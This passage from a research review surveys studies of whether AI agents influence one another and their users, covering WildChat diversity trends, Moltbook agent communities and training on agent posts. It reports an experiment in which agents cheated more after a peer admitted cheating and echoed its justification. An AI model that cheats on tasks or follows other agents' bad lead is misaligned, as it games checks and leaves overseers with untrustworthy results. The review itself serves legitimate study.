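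The simulations show a loss of diversity, but they are weak evidence about false beliefs because the topics were matters of opinion and the agents received no new evidence from outside. The model's bias may also have pushed the opinions towards one end.

For evidence from real users, the researchers analysed WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. They extracted concepts from the users' messages and arranged them in a tree of related ideas. Their main measure of diversity depends on how large a branch two randomly chosen concepts share. It is 0 if all the concepts are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. In a tree of a million concepts, a score of 0.5 corresponds to pairs that share a branch of about 1,000 concepts.

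Diversity in concepts related to morality, politics or religion fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards on all three dates when the website switched to a newer model version. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1 per cent of users and, after controlling for differences between them, found that all six measures of diversity fell after version changes. Only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure just missed the usual threshold.

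The researchers describe the results as "partially supporting the hypothesis" and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. Users may have moved different tasks to different models, or something else may have changed around the same dates. A new model version might also lead people to ask about fewer subjects because it answers differently, even if it learned nothing from earlier users. A person can also ask about fewer subjects without changing any beliefs. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised trials, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users.

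### Whether agents on Moltbook influence one another

Moltbook lets researchers look for influence among agents outside a laboratory. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found almost no lasting influence there. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups and found that its next posts were no more like its most upvoted ones than its least upvoted ones. Randomly shuffling the votes gave practically the same result. They also compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on someone else's post. Its later posts moved no closer to that post than to a random one from the same day.

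These tests covered both meaning and wording, but they averaged over many posts, so a single new name could spread without noticeably changing the average. They are therefore stronger evidence against broad imitation than against small conventions.

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reach a more positive conclusion from about a month of activity by 148,000 agents. They grouped similar posts in 189 communities and asked a language model whether each group followed a clear norm. In 130 of the communities, at least one group did. Agents also objected to unwanted behaviour. When automated posts for trading a digital token flooded the platform, communities on other subjects had 886 posts discussing them, and 305 of those were complaints.

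Posts in one community may look alike because the agents write about the same subject, run on the same model or follow the same owner's instructions, so recurring patterns do not show that agents learned from one another. Feng and colleagues report that 71 per cent of the agents they tested moved further from their stated personas after their most upvoted post. But agents also moved away from their personas over time, and without a control group the effect of votes cannot be separated from this trend.

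Human direction makes both studies harder to interpret. An agent that follows OpenClaw's schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person can prompt it at any time. Li used the regularity of posting to classify 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. About 15 per cent seemed autonomous, 55 per cent seemed human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. None of six widely reported phenomena, including an invented religion called Crustafarianism, began with a clearly autonomous account.

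Timing is an imperfect test of whether an agent or a person wrote a post, because software can post irregularly and people can schedule their own text to post at regular intervals. One owner can also run hundreds of agents, so an apparent shared norm may be a single person's instruction.

A controlled experiment in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) gives clearer evidence that agents can influence each other. Researchers randomly assigned peers to teams of agents and varied only what the peer said. A peer that admitted cheating increased cheating, and one that reported the problem honestly reduced it by more. Agents that cheated also paraphrased the peer's justification. GPT and Kimi agents had usually written their answer before the peer spoke, so the message could not change it. This timing may be one reason why comments on Moltbook have so little effect. The experiment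 does not show whether the influence lasted beyond the task.

### From a chance choice to a lasting norm

Moltbook's posts could also influence agents through training. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) further trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 232,000 posts. Its score on a truthfulness test fell from 37 to 19 per cent. Training on the same amount of Reddit text lowered the score to 21 per cent, so little of the fall was specific to text from agents. The test did not measure whether the model picked up any convention from Moltbook.

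The evidence for the whole chain is therefore uneven:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents settle on an arbitrary name | Observed in naming games |
| A message changes what other agents do | Observed in teams with randomly assigned peers, but with no lasting effect found on Moltbook |
| Written instructions change many agents' behaviour | Observed on Moltbook, though not for a name that agents had settled on by chance |
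| Training on agents' posts changes a model | Observed for truthfulness, with a similar effect from Reddit posts |
| Later models inherit an arbitrary name and spread it further | Modelled by Riis |
| Feedback entrenches a false belief | Modelled by Qiu and colleagues, with partial support from falling diversity in WildChat |

Researchers could use existing methods to test the untested steps together. They could let many populations settle by chance on one of two invented names, have each population write documents that use its name, and train a fresh copy of the model on each set of documents. New agents running on those copies would play the game, starting with empty records. If they settled on the inherited name far more than half the time, the convention would have outlasted every agent that helped choose it. Repeating the cycle would show whether the name becomes less common, holds steady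 or becomes more common with each generation.
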